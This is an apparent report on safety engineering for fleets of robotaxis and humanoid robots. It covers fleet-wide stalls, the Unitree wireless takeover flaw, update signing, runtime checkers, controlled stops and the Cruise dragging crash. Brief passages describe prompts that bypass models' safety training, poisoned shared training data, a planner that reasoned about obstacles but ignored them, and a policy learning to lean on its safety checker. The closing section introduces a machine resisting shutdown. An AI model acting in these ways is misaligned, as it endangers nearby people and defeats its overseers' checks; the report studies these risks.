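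The stall also affected companies that had no part in it. China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, which stopped Pony.ai and WeRide, as well as Baidu, from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

Cars can fail together without any software fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio park, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. The cars had gathered there because that was where the passengers were.

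Heavy rain caused another stall on 18 November. Waymo had reduced its San Francisco fleet before the storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but cars still blocked flooded streets, and the company paused service at about 11 a.m. In the spring, cars had instead driven into deep water. Stricter rules about water may have made the cars stop more readily in November, though that is a guess.

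### The Unitree disclosure

An intruder can also affect many machines at once. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could give someone within wireless range complete control of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2 robots (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). Unitree had built the same encryption keys into its robots, so a key that worked on one also worked on the others.

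The researchers warned that a compromised robot could find and take over others nearby without human help. An intruder could also copy the robot's data and block new firmware without the owner noticing. Makris described a demonstration that only restarted a robot, so the spread between robots is the researchers' judgement of what was possible. IEEE Spectrum doesn't report that it happened.

How far such an intrusion could spread depends on how close together the robots are. Let R be the average number of other robots that each compromised robot takes over. If R is below 1, one break-in reaches 1/(1 − R) robots on average, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the intrusion can keep spreading until no robots are left within reach. R would be low for single robots in scattered laboratories, but could be well above 1 for 50 robots side by side in a warehouse.

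The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and by their account it stopped responding in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. However, isolation can also prevent a robot from receiving the fixes.

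Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that intruders are actively exploiting. That duty does not cover a flaw that researchers have found but no intruder has used.

Other makers' robots have security gaps too, as well as Unitree's. In an August 2025 survey of humanoid security, Priyanka Surve and colleagues compared 39 known kinds of attack with 35 defences and scored three robots: Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit. The scores, which ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%, measure how well a robot's defences cover the listed attacks, weighted by risk, so 79.5% doesn't mean that four out of five attacks would fail. The survey also treats the over-the-air update channel as one source of humanoids' vulnerability.

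Robots from different makers can share weaknesses too. Li and colleagues point out that many robot models build on open language models such as LLaMA and inherit their vulnerabilities, including to prompts that bypass their safety training. Makers may also train on the same public recordings. Open X-Embodiment, for example, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and corrupted recordings in such a collection could affect robots from several companies. A customer who buys from two makers to avoid a common failure might therefore still be exposed to one.

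### Protecting the update channel from outsiders

The update channel reaches every machine in the fleet, so an intruder who stole the maker's private signing key could produce packages that all of them would accept.

Makers can reduce this risk by requiring several keys to sign a release. For example, five employees could each hold one, with signatures required from any three. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an intruder has about a one in 100,000 chance of getting at least three that year. The risk is far higher if all five employees store their keys in the same cloud account, because one break-in would expose every key. Requiring three people also slows down an urgent repair at night.

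Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicles, uses two repositories. One holds signed descriptions of all approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. The other has to be online because it selects which of those packages each car should install. A car installs a package only if its descriptions in the two repositories match. An intruder who controlled only the online repository could send a car the wrong approved package or hold back an update, but could not make the car accept new malicious software.

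An old release with a known security flaw still has the maker's genuine signature, so many devices store a minimum version number and refuse anything older. This can block a rollback. When Tesla returned cars to the previous version after the false collision warnings in FSD Beta 10.3, it needed the cars to accept older software. A maker can keep rollbacks possible by raising the minimum only after a new release has worked reliably, or by signing the old software again under a higher number. Until the maker raises the minimum, an intruder could still install the old release and exploit its flaw.

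A separate key for each robot would have limited the damage in Unitree's case, since a stolen key would open only one machine. But the maker would then have to create, store and replace thousands of keys, and an owner whose robot lost its key might have to send the robot in for repair.

### When a shared repair helps

Shared software also lets a maker repair every machine at once. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and by the same date all 3,791 cars in the later recall had received this interim update, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). No taxi company could retrain 3,791 human drivers that quickly. But a fast update may not fix the fault. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that after a software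 update for flooding, Waymo had to pause service in Atlanta because a car again drove into a flooded street.

Fast repair helps most when failures happen one at a time. After one Waymo car lost sight of a police officer's signal in May, the company could correct the others before most of them met the same situation. During the power cut, cars ran into the same problem within hours of each other. Waymo had about 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension, and it did not announce the software change until three days later.

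A repair also has to reach machines that have already failed. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start normally to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A driverless car that failed in the same way might be stuck on an elevated road until someone could repair it.

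### Containing a failure, and what it costs

A maker could limit how far one fault reaches by permanently dividing its fleet between two releases. Suppose each release in the example fleet runs on 2,000 cars and has its own trigger, with a 0.001 chance of occurring each day. A mass stall would then happen about every 500 days instead of every 1,000, but would usually involve only 2,000 cars. The average would remain four stalls a day. Both halves would stop on the same day only about once in a million days, if the triggers are independent.

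Two software releases from one carmaker probably wouldn't fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than independent faults would explain. The carmaker's releases would have much more in common than those programs, including training data, maps and remote staff, and a power cut would affect both. The maker would also have to test two releases and prepare every security fix twice, and cars on the older release might keep known faults for longer.

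Makers can also stage an update by region. If 4,000 cars were spread evenly over 15 cities, a first stage of 400 could cover one whole city and half of another, or about 27 cars in each city. Updating a whole city at once lets the maker warn local emergency services and have crews ready, but a bad update could stop every car there. If the first stage is spread across all 15 cities, a bad update would leave fewer stalled cars to clear in each, but every city would have some. Either way, the last cars to receive an update keep the old fault until it arrives. Separate servers for each region would also stop one server failure from reaching every city, though the maker would have to run and secure more of them.

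An offline fallback lets a machine handle a problem without help from a server or a remote assistant. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake. Smith calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Waymo's new blackout marking should reduce requests for remote help, but a car with no connection might not receive it.

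To work offline, a car would have to cross dark intersections or find a safe place to park on its own judgement. That would remove a check by remote assistants that may have prevented some bad decisions. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. With made-up rates of one unsafe crossing in 1,000 and nine in ten of those caught by assistants, 7,000 crossings would include about seven unsafe ones without the check and fewer than one with it. To choose between the two risks, Waymo would need to know how often its assistants had told a car to wait when it would otherwise have crossed, and how often they had been right.

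## What can limit a learned model while the machine is running?

A runtime safeguard runs on board the machine, so unlike a remote assistant, it doesn't need a working connection or a free member of staff. In the usual design, the learned policy proposes an action, and a much simpler component that engineers have checked thoroughly permits, alters or replaces it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed such a design, called Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a running system's control software without having to trust the new version.

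Suppose a humanoid's policy proposes to swing a box to the left at 1.2 metres per second. If nobody is nearby, the checker permits the movement. If someone is standing a little way off, it lowers the speed, and if someone is in the path of the box, it makes the robot hold still. The checker works from a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and needs no information about how to lift a box. Engineers can therefore test it over the whole range of those numbers and sometimes prove that it works, which they can't do for a network with billions of weights.

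However, a checker that only measures distance permits any harm that doesn't involve getting too close to someone. It wouldn't have kept the half-finished tax return out of the recycling. It can also intervene when there is no danger. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and the checker wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it interrupts the work 3.6 times an hour, and the staff may well ask for a looser setting. The replacement action also has to be safe, and stopping isn't always safe for a robot on two legs.

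### A speed limit that depends on distance

A control-barrier rule limits how fast a machine may use up its remaining safety margin. Let d be the distance between a robot and a person, and d_min the closest the robot may come. The margin is h = d − d_min, and the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If the person stands still, the margin shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so the rule becomes

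v ≤ α(d − d_min).

With α at 1 per second and d_min at 0.5 m, a robot 1.5 m away may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.8 m it may approach at up to 0.3 m/s, and at 0.5 m it must stop. A robot that always moved at the limit would go from 1.5 m to 0.87 m in the first second and be at 0.55 m after three seconds, but never reach 0.5 m.

The checker then selects the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. At a distance of 0.8 m, it leaves a proposed speed of 0.2 m/s unchanged but reduces 0.7 m/s to 0.3 m/s. *VLSA* (2025) adds a plug-in constraint layer to existing VLA models at run time, without retraining them.

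The rule protects people only if its assumptions hold. Suppose the sensors overstate the distance by 0.3 m. When the robot is really 0.8 m away, the checker receives 1.1 m and permits 0.6 m/s, twice the intended speed. The robot could keep moving slowly forward until it was 0.2 m from the person. Engineers who expect an error of that size can raise d_min to 0.8 m, but a robot with accurate sensors would then stop too far away to hand someone a cup.

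The margin also shrinks when someone walks towards the robot, even if the robot is standing still. If the person is 0.8 m away and approaching at 1 m/s, the rule would require the robot to back away at 0.7 m/s. A robot with a wall behind it would have no permitted action, so the maker has to decide beforehand what it should do in that case.

α has to suit how hard the machine can brake. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of αv. With α at 1 per second, that is 1 m/s² at a speed of 1.0 m/s. With α at 5 per second, the rule would permit 5 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m and then require the robot to slow at 25 m/s², far more than the grip of its feet allows.

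The checker also needs a dependable computer. Nvidia, which supplies computers for robots, offers Halos for Robotics, an extension of a safety programme that it launched for cars in 2025. The company describes Halos as combining hardware, software and inspection services to help manufacturers meet safety standards. Such hardware could make the checker less likely to crash or miscalculate, but it wouldn't show whether half a metre is the right distance. Nvidia's description also doesn't show how often robots that use Halos hurt people.

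### Training the policy to avoid hazards

Makers can also try to train the policy to propose fewer dangerous actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this by giving the policy a separate safety cost alongside its reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_r whose expected cost J_c stays within a limit b. In simplified form, it maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − b),

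where λ works like a price on unsafe behaviour. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so engineers don't have to guess a fixed penalty.

The policy learned in simulated homes drawn from 150,000 indoor scenes. The researchers filled them with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles the robot had seen but could no longer see, fragile objects close together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each time step in which the robot broke a safety rule usually added 1 to its violation score. The comparison policy, FLaRe, had trained only for task success.

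| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost per attempt, FLaRe | Safety cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks combined, cost fell by 83.58% and success rose slightly. But the fetching robot still incurred a cost of about eight per attempt. Training allowed this because the researchers had set the limit, b, at 20% of FLaRe's cost. The limit applies to the average, so a policy could meet it with many harmless attempts and a few very bad ones.

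The policy stayed fairly cautious in scenes designed to make every attempt fail. Its average cost there was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. But its caution depended heavily on the training scenes. When the researchers trained it in single rooms without the special hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01. Changing the colours in the test scenes also raised the cost of picking things up, from 0.37 to 1.82. The five hazards did not include a moving person.

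### From a price on danger to a safe region

A robot can be in serious trouble before it has broken any rule. Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 20 m ahead and no room to steer around it. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. It hasn't hit anything yet, but every action open to it ends in a collision. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a policy to avoid such situations by estimating

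V(s) = max_π min_t γᵗℓ(s_t).

Here ℓ is the safety margin in a given situation, and it is negative when the robot breaks a safety rule. The minimum is the margin at the worst future moment, with later moments discounted by γ, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the robot could behave from now on. If V is negative, even the best behaviour leads to a violation.

A second network learns to estimate this value from camera images. Training improves only task performance when the policy's action looks safe, and otherwise only moves the policy towards safer actions. The margins come from a vision-language model, which scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The researchers calibrate these scores with a label for each attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened.

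The method was tested in five simulated environments, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. Its success rate was on average 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost, but its results give an average reduction of about 47% across the environments, or 55% if the costs are added together first. The navigation results also include VisionCBF, an earlier method that uses control barriers.

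| Method, navigation task | Success without violations | Safety cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 45% | 13.2 |
| VisionCBF | 24% | 1.22 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 |

In one environment, VisionCBF had the lowest safety cost but completed about half as many attempts as the policy without any safety method. Control barriers are usually criticised for this kind of trade-off, but VisionCBF improved both success and safety in the other four environments. When ShieldVLA used a plain collision signal instead of graded scores, the safety cost on a small wheeled robot fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but success also fell, from 54% to 31%.

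In ShieldVLA's best result, nearly a third of attempts still failed or involved a violation. Tayal and Nambi deploy the trained policy without a runtime checker, which would be hard to justify near people given these results. They haven't tested it on physical robots, and they acknowledge that the method needs enough experience of near-dangerous situations, which is hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare. A video model can supply some of that experience. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains policies on the collision risk that such a model predicts for imagined actions, so the robot doesn't have to try them.

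There is little evidence from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues ran their policy on a two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or violation rates. *LEASH* (2026), which introduces a safety layer for robots directed by general-purpose AI models, describes a "Human-Presence Gap". These robots proceeded smoothly in simulated scenes, but in similar real scenes they struggled to do their task while working alongside a person. Violation rates measured in simulation may therefore be too low for situations in which a violation could injure someone.

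### Rules, refusals and questions

Some dangers depend on what objects are and what people intend. A robot carrying a full glass may be moving slowly and well away from everyone, but it shouldn't set the glass down on a running computer. A language model can check a proposed step against a written rule about liquids and electrical equipment, and reject it. This takes longer than a distance check, and as Li and colleagues warn, the delay can make a correct decision useless. It therefore makes sense to run the language model's check before the robot starts a step, and the distance check throughout.

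Early language-model planners seldom refused hazardous tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a 2024 test in which nine of them received such tasks in a simulated household. With GPT-4, the most cautious planner rejected only 10% of the tasks that described the hazard in detail. Current models are far more capable, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. But the same survey describes a newer system that discussed obstacles in its written reasoning and then ignored them in its plans. In another evaluation, researchers let a leading model control a robot's hand directly and halted the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware. In tests, people have also found ways around models' refusals.

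Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, with a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans a task and calls a VLA model to carry out the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether this kind of planner refuses unsafe tool calls (commands to use one of the robot's functions), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to intervene when it is uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark also covers limits on payload and reach, and decisions about whether to stop or continue. The tests include tasks the robot can do, which matters because a planner that refused everything would be safe but have no practical use.

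Google's announcements describe the benchmark but give no scores, and refer readers to a separate safety report for details. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also report that it halted a humanoid when someone was near and resumed work only once the area was clear, but they don't say how quickly the robot halted. On a different test, finding the moment of an event in a video, the model's average error was 0.96 seconds. If the model noticed a person that late, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s would travel almost a metre in the meantime.

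Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, prohibits users from using the company's robotics models for "safety-critical applications or work", such as healthcare and transportation. A humanoid maker could still use the model to catch a badly chosen task, but under these terms it would need something else to protect people from the robot's arms.

Asking a person also requires a decision about when to ask. If a wrong guess would do 50 times as much harm as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. The difficulty is that a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues proposed a way to correct for this:

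1. Engineers collect example tasks for which they know the right next step.
2. The model scores several possible steps for each task.
3. Engineers set a threshold so that the right step scores above it in, say, 90% of the examples.
4. On a new task, the robot acts if only one step scores above the threshold, and otherwise asks.

The 90% figure holds for new tasks only if they resemble the examples. Someone also has to answer the questions, and a burst of them could overwhelm the staff, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

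### Which limits survive an update?

A limit is more likely to survive an update if it doesn't depend on the part that the update changes.

| Limit | Effect of retraining the policy | What else could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution trained into the policy | May weaken or disappear | Fine-tuning for a new job |
| Separate distance rule | None on the rule itself | New sensors, slower firmware, changed settings |
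| Written rule for a language model | None on the wording | A new language model that interprets it differently |
| Motor too weak to crush a hand | None | A stronger replacement motor |

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA put the caution into the same weights as the robot's other behaviour, so engineers would have to test it again after every retraining. Ren's threshold applies to only one version of the model, so each new version needs a new one. A distance rule lasts longer if it is separate from the learned model. The emergency brake in FSD Beta 10.3 was not separate, because it depended on the networks that the update had disturbed.

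A new policy can also rely too much on a rule that hasn't changed. If engineers train the policy with the checker switched on and don't penalise interventions, it may learn to head towards people at full speed and leave the braking to the checker. The robot would still keep its distance, and the violation count would stay at zero until a sensor failed. Counting interventions would reveal the change earlier. If the checker stepped in three times an hour under the old release and 30 times under the new one, engineers would have a reason to hold the update back.

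For humanoids that keep learning after deployment, Nguyen and colleagues sort existing safeguards into a framework of five layers and assess how mature they are. They find two gaps. One is the missing protection for safety skills during updates. The survey calls the absent requirement monotonicity, and if q_i(s_k) is the robot's score on protected ability i after k updates, it can be written as

q_i(s_{k+1}) ≥ q_i(s_k) for every i.

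Tests are noisy, so a maker would have to tolerate small drops in score. With 100 trials, chance typically shifts a score of 0.98 by about 0.014 up or down. But if the maker tolerated a loss of 0.01 at each update, ten updates could lower the score from 0.98 to 0.88 without breaking the rule. Comparing each candidate with the first approved release would prevent this gradual loss, though the maker would need thousands of trials per ability to measure differences that small.

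The survey proposes a gate that checks each update before the robot adopts it, within limits that people set. The gate uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the changed robot would do. According to the survey, world models are gradually taking over this checking from people. That would make frequent updates practical, but a world model trained on the robot's own recordings may be unreliable in the same situations as the policy. If the recordings never show a sleeve catching in the robot's fingers, the world model may predict that event badly too. The survey also finds that developers increasingly add small, removable modules instead of changing the main weights. Removing such a module undoes a bad change, much like a rollback.

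The other gap is that existing safeguards largely overlook the robot's body. Suppose a technician fits a gripper that is 15 cm longer than the old one, and nobody updates the measurements in the software. When the checker calculates that the hand is 0.8 m from a person, the fingertips are only 0.65 m away. The rule should limit the approach to 0.15 m/s, but the checker permits 0.3 m/s. The policy and the rule are both unchanged, so a safeguard that runs only when the software changes would not catch the error.

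## Can a moving machine be stopped without doing harm?

Many safeguards stop the machine when no better action is available. That works for an industrial arm, which stands on a fixed base and has brakes that clamp its joints when the power goes off. A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance and falls without it. A driverless car may stop in the middle of a freeway.

### Cutting the power to a balancing robot

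Machine-safety standards divide stops into categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards, as in an ordinary production pause. Under the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. It also shouldn't create new hazards, such as upsetting a load, as Control Design notes elsewhere.

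A balancing robot can't easily meet both requirements. Standing still under power is a category 2 stop, which doesn't count as an emergency stop, and cutting the power at once makes the robot fall. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. His company sells safety systems for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his warning is consistent with the mechanics.

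A stiff pole 1.7 metres long, starting at a lean of five degrees, hits the floor in a little over a second, with its top moving at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and hips, and might land more slowly. But if it weighs 90 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall still releases about 700 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from 3.6 m. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering body IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 66 kg. Mint reports that some now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and Agility's newest is heavier.

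### A controlled stop on two legs

A category 1 stop for a biped has to end in a posture that needs no power, such as sitting or kneeling. In general terms, it could run as follows:

1. A safety controller receives the stop signal and starts a timer.
2. The robot's arms stop working and draw any load close to its body, because a box held at arm's length pulls the robot forward.
3. If the robot is walking, it takes one or more further steps to absorb its forward motion.
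4. With both feet on the floor, it bends its legs until its body rests on its knees or seat.
5. The controller checks that the joints are still, then cuts the power. If the timer runs out first, it cuts the power anyway.

Step 3 is necessary because a walking robot has momentum. In a simple model, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest only if it puts a foot at a distance

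d = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call that spot the capture point. With h at 0.9 m, it lies 0.15 m ahead at 0.5 m/s and 0.30 m ahead at 1 m/s. If the robot's toes reach only 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass, it can just stop on the spot at the lower speed, but at the higher one it has to take another step.

Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid new hazards during a stop, yet the movements that keep a humanoid upright can create them. For example, a step the robot takes to keep its balance may land where somebody is crouching to pick something up.

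A more serious weakness is that steps 2 to 4 rely on the robot's balance software, sensors and joints. A simple safety controller can cut the power even if the main computer has crashed, but it can't walk the robot to a halt. An update that damages the balance software could therefore both prevent a controlled stop and make an emergency more likely.

Safety ratings don't show whether the manoeuvre will work. The safety controller on Agility's Digit provides functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Prather and Keller argue that hourly failure rates suit components but not balance, because balance depends on the robot's movements and surroundings and can fail even when every component works. When they wrote, there was no standard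 test of a robot's ability to recover its balance.

Operating records can't yet show that humanoid robots stop safely. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if every stop in that time had been safe, the rule of three would only show that unsafe stops occur less than about once in 22,000 hours.

### From a stop button to a robot that kneels

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the only safety-rated function up to the third generation of Digit was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, the robot fell. The company next put a safety controller on board that can intervene when the main software has a fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop that works when the robot loses its connection, and a handheld control for the customer's staff.

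Agility acknowledges that this was still not enough to guarantee people's safety, so every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. At a trade show in May 2025, Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, said that humanoids across the industry lacked even the basic red stop button and that none was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects, according to Tech Briefs (2025).

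Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as its first robot designed to do this. It weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). When its sensors detect someone nearby, the robot can move away, stop or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

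Kneeling makes sense because a shorter robot can't fall as far sideways. Prather and Keller give, as an example and not a recommendation, a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height, which would be about 1.8 m for Digit 5. Suppose the robot needs 1.5 seconds to detect a person and kneel. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time, so the robot would have to start reacting when the person was 4.2 m away. At a blind corner, the person may first come into view at 2 m. The video therefore shows one of the hardest cases, but one successful take doesn't show how often the robot kneels in time.

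Independent evidence of Digit's safety is not yet available. In June 2026, Nvidia described work to check Digit's safety software in its inspection lab before "final third-party certification". Customers with early access will get Digit 5 in mid-2027, and Koetsier expects wider availability late that year. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) cautions that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar wheeled robots.

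David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that if its 176-pound (80 kg) 4NE1 robot detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This would keep most of its weight close to its feet, so a person standing a metre away would probably be safe, but a toddler or a pet beside its legs would not. The method may also depend on how the knee fails. A limp knee folds easily, but one locked straight could make the robot topple like a pole. Mint's article gives no test results, only Reger's description.

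Some makers avoid the problem by not using legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Such a robot can lose power without falling, but it can't climb stairs.

### The standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means, including self-balancing robots on two wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft still under expert review, and Mint reports that the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. On those dates, Digit robots that work outside safety cages would reach customers before the standard that covers them is published.

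The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out homes, road vehicles and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It therefore doesn't cover a humanoid that performs in a restaurant, or one that a person steers from another room. ISO will separately develop a second part on how customers integrate the robots into particular jobs.

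ISO 13482, an existing standard for personal-care robots, applies in some places that the new standard leaves out. Prather and Keller find that it calls for makers to minimise instability but refers to wheelchair tests and doesn't cover self-balancing robots.

Employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics, another maker of legged robots, are among the leaders of the US delegation working on ISO 25785-1. They probably know more than anyone about how these machines fall, but their employers will have to meet whatever limits the standard sets.

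### Where a car can stop

The equivalent for an automated vehicle is the minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, describes it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop, because the safest available place varies.

Stopping in the lane can be reasonable on a city street but deadly on a freeway, as the crashes involving stopped Teslas in Arizona and Florida suggest. Suppose a driver coming up behind a stopped car takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs about 25 m to stop on a city street at 11 m/s (40 km/h), and about 109 m on a freeway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If a bend in the freeway hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, the driver hits it at about 20 m/s.

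To reach a safer place, a car has to keep driving with the fault. A car with a failed side camera, for example, may have to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. Makers therefore fit backup brakes, steering and power so that the car can complete a short manoeuvre after one of these fails. The software also has to identify correctly what has happened, because pulling over can be the wrong response.

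### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

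Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. The software was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, so the car tried to do so. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as a person. The car stopped because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

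Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November and changed the software so that a car would stay put after this type of collision. Staying put can also be dangerous, since a car that stopped in a freeway lane after a light scrape could cause a second crash. The update improved how the car chooses between staying put and moving, but that choice still depends on recognising what the car has hit.

Cruise's account of the crash made the consequences worse. California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise had tried to play the full video to officials, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and employees didn't point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement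 and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. A year later, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal with federal prosecutors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### One command, thousands of situations

An operator who sends a stop command to a whole fleet can't choose a suitable place for each machine. Suppose a taxi company with 4,000 cars orders them all to stop immediately. With invented but plausible numbers, the cars might be spread out like this:

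| Where the cars are | Cars | Effect of an immediate stop |
|---|---|---|
| Parked or charging | 1,400 | None |
| In a lane on a city street | 2,500 | Each blocks a lane |
| In an intersection | 55 | Each blocks several directions |
| In a freeway lane | 40 | Fast traffic may hit them |
| On a railway crossing or outside a fire station | 5 | A train may hit them, or fire engines can't leave |

The company could instead tell each car to find a safe place to stop. If the 2,600 moving cars each drove another half a mile, they would cover 1,300 miles on software that the company no longer trusted. Suppose each car that stopped in a freeway lane had a one in 100 chance of causing a serious crash. The command to stop immediately would then cause 0.4 serious crashes on average. Counting only those crashes against it, that command would be the better choice if the fault caused a serious crash more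 often than once every 3,250 miles. For comparison, Waymo's cars are in an injury crash of any kind about once every 1.5 million miles.

For most software faults, then, the company should let the cars park. This doesn't apply when an intruder is steering the cars, because every extra second could cause harm and a command that relies on the compromised software to park them may have no effect.

A lost connection can stop a whole fleet without anyone ordering it, because many safety systems expect a regular signal and stop the machine if it fails to arrive. If a warehouse had used 50 robots like the earlier Digit, with its external controller, a radio failure could have made them all fall over. With a category 1 stop, they would sit down instead, which is much better unless one is blocking a fire exit. Bivans proposes that robots exchange constant signals with a site-wide safety system, which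 could warn people before a robot becomes unstable but would also add another point of failure shared by every robot on the site. Robots could keep working through a brief interruption, but a real stop order lost in that interruption would then take longer to have any effect.

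## Would a goal-directed machine accept being stopped or changed?

A stop order can fail because the signal gets lost or the robot loses its balance. In theory, it can also fail because the machine acts to prevent the stop. A planner that picks the actions with the best expected results could do this without a survival instinct, because it may calculate that it achieves less when it is off.

### Why most goals favour staying on

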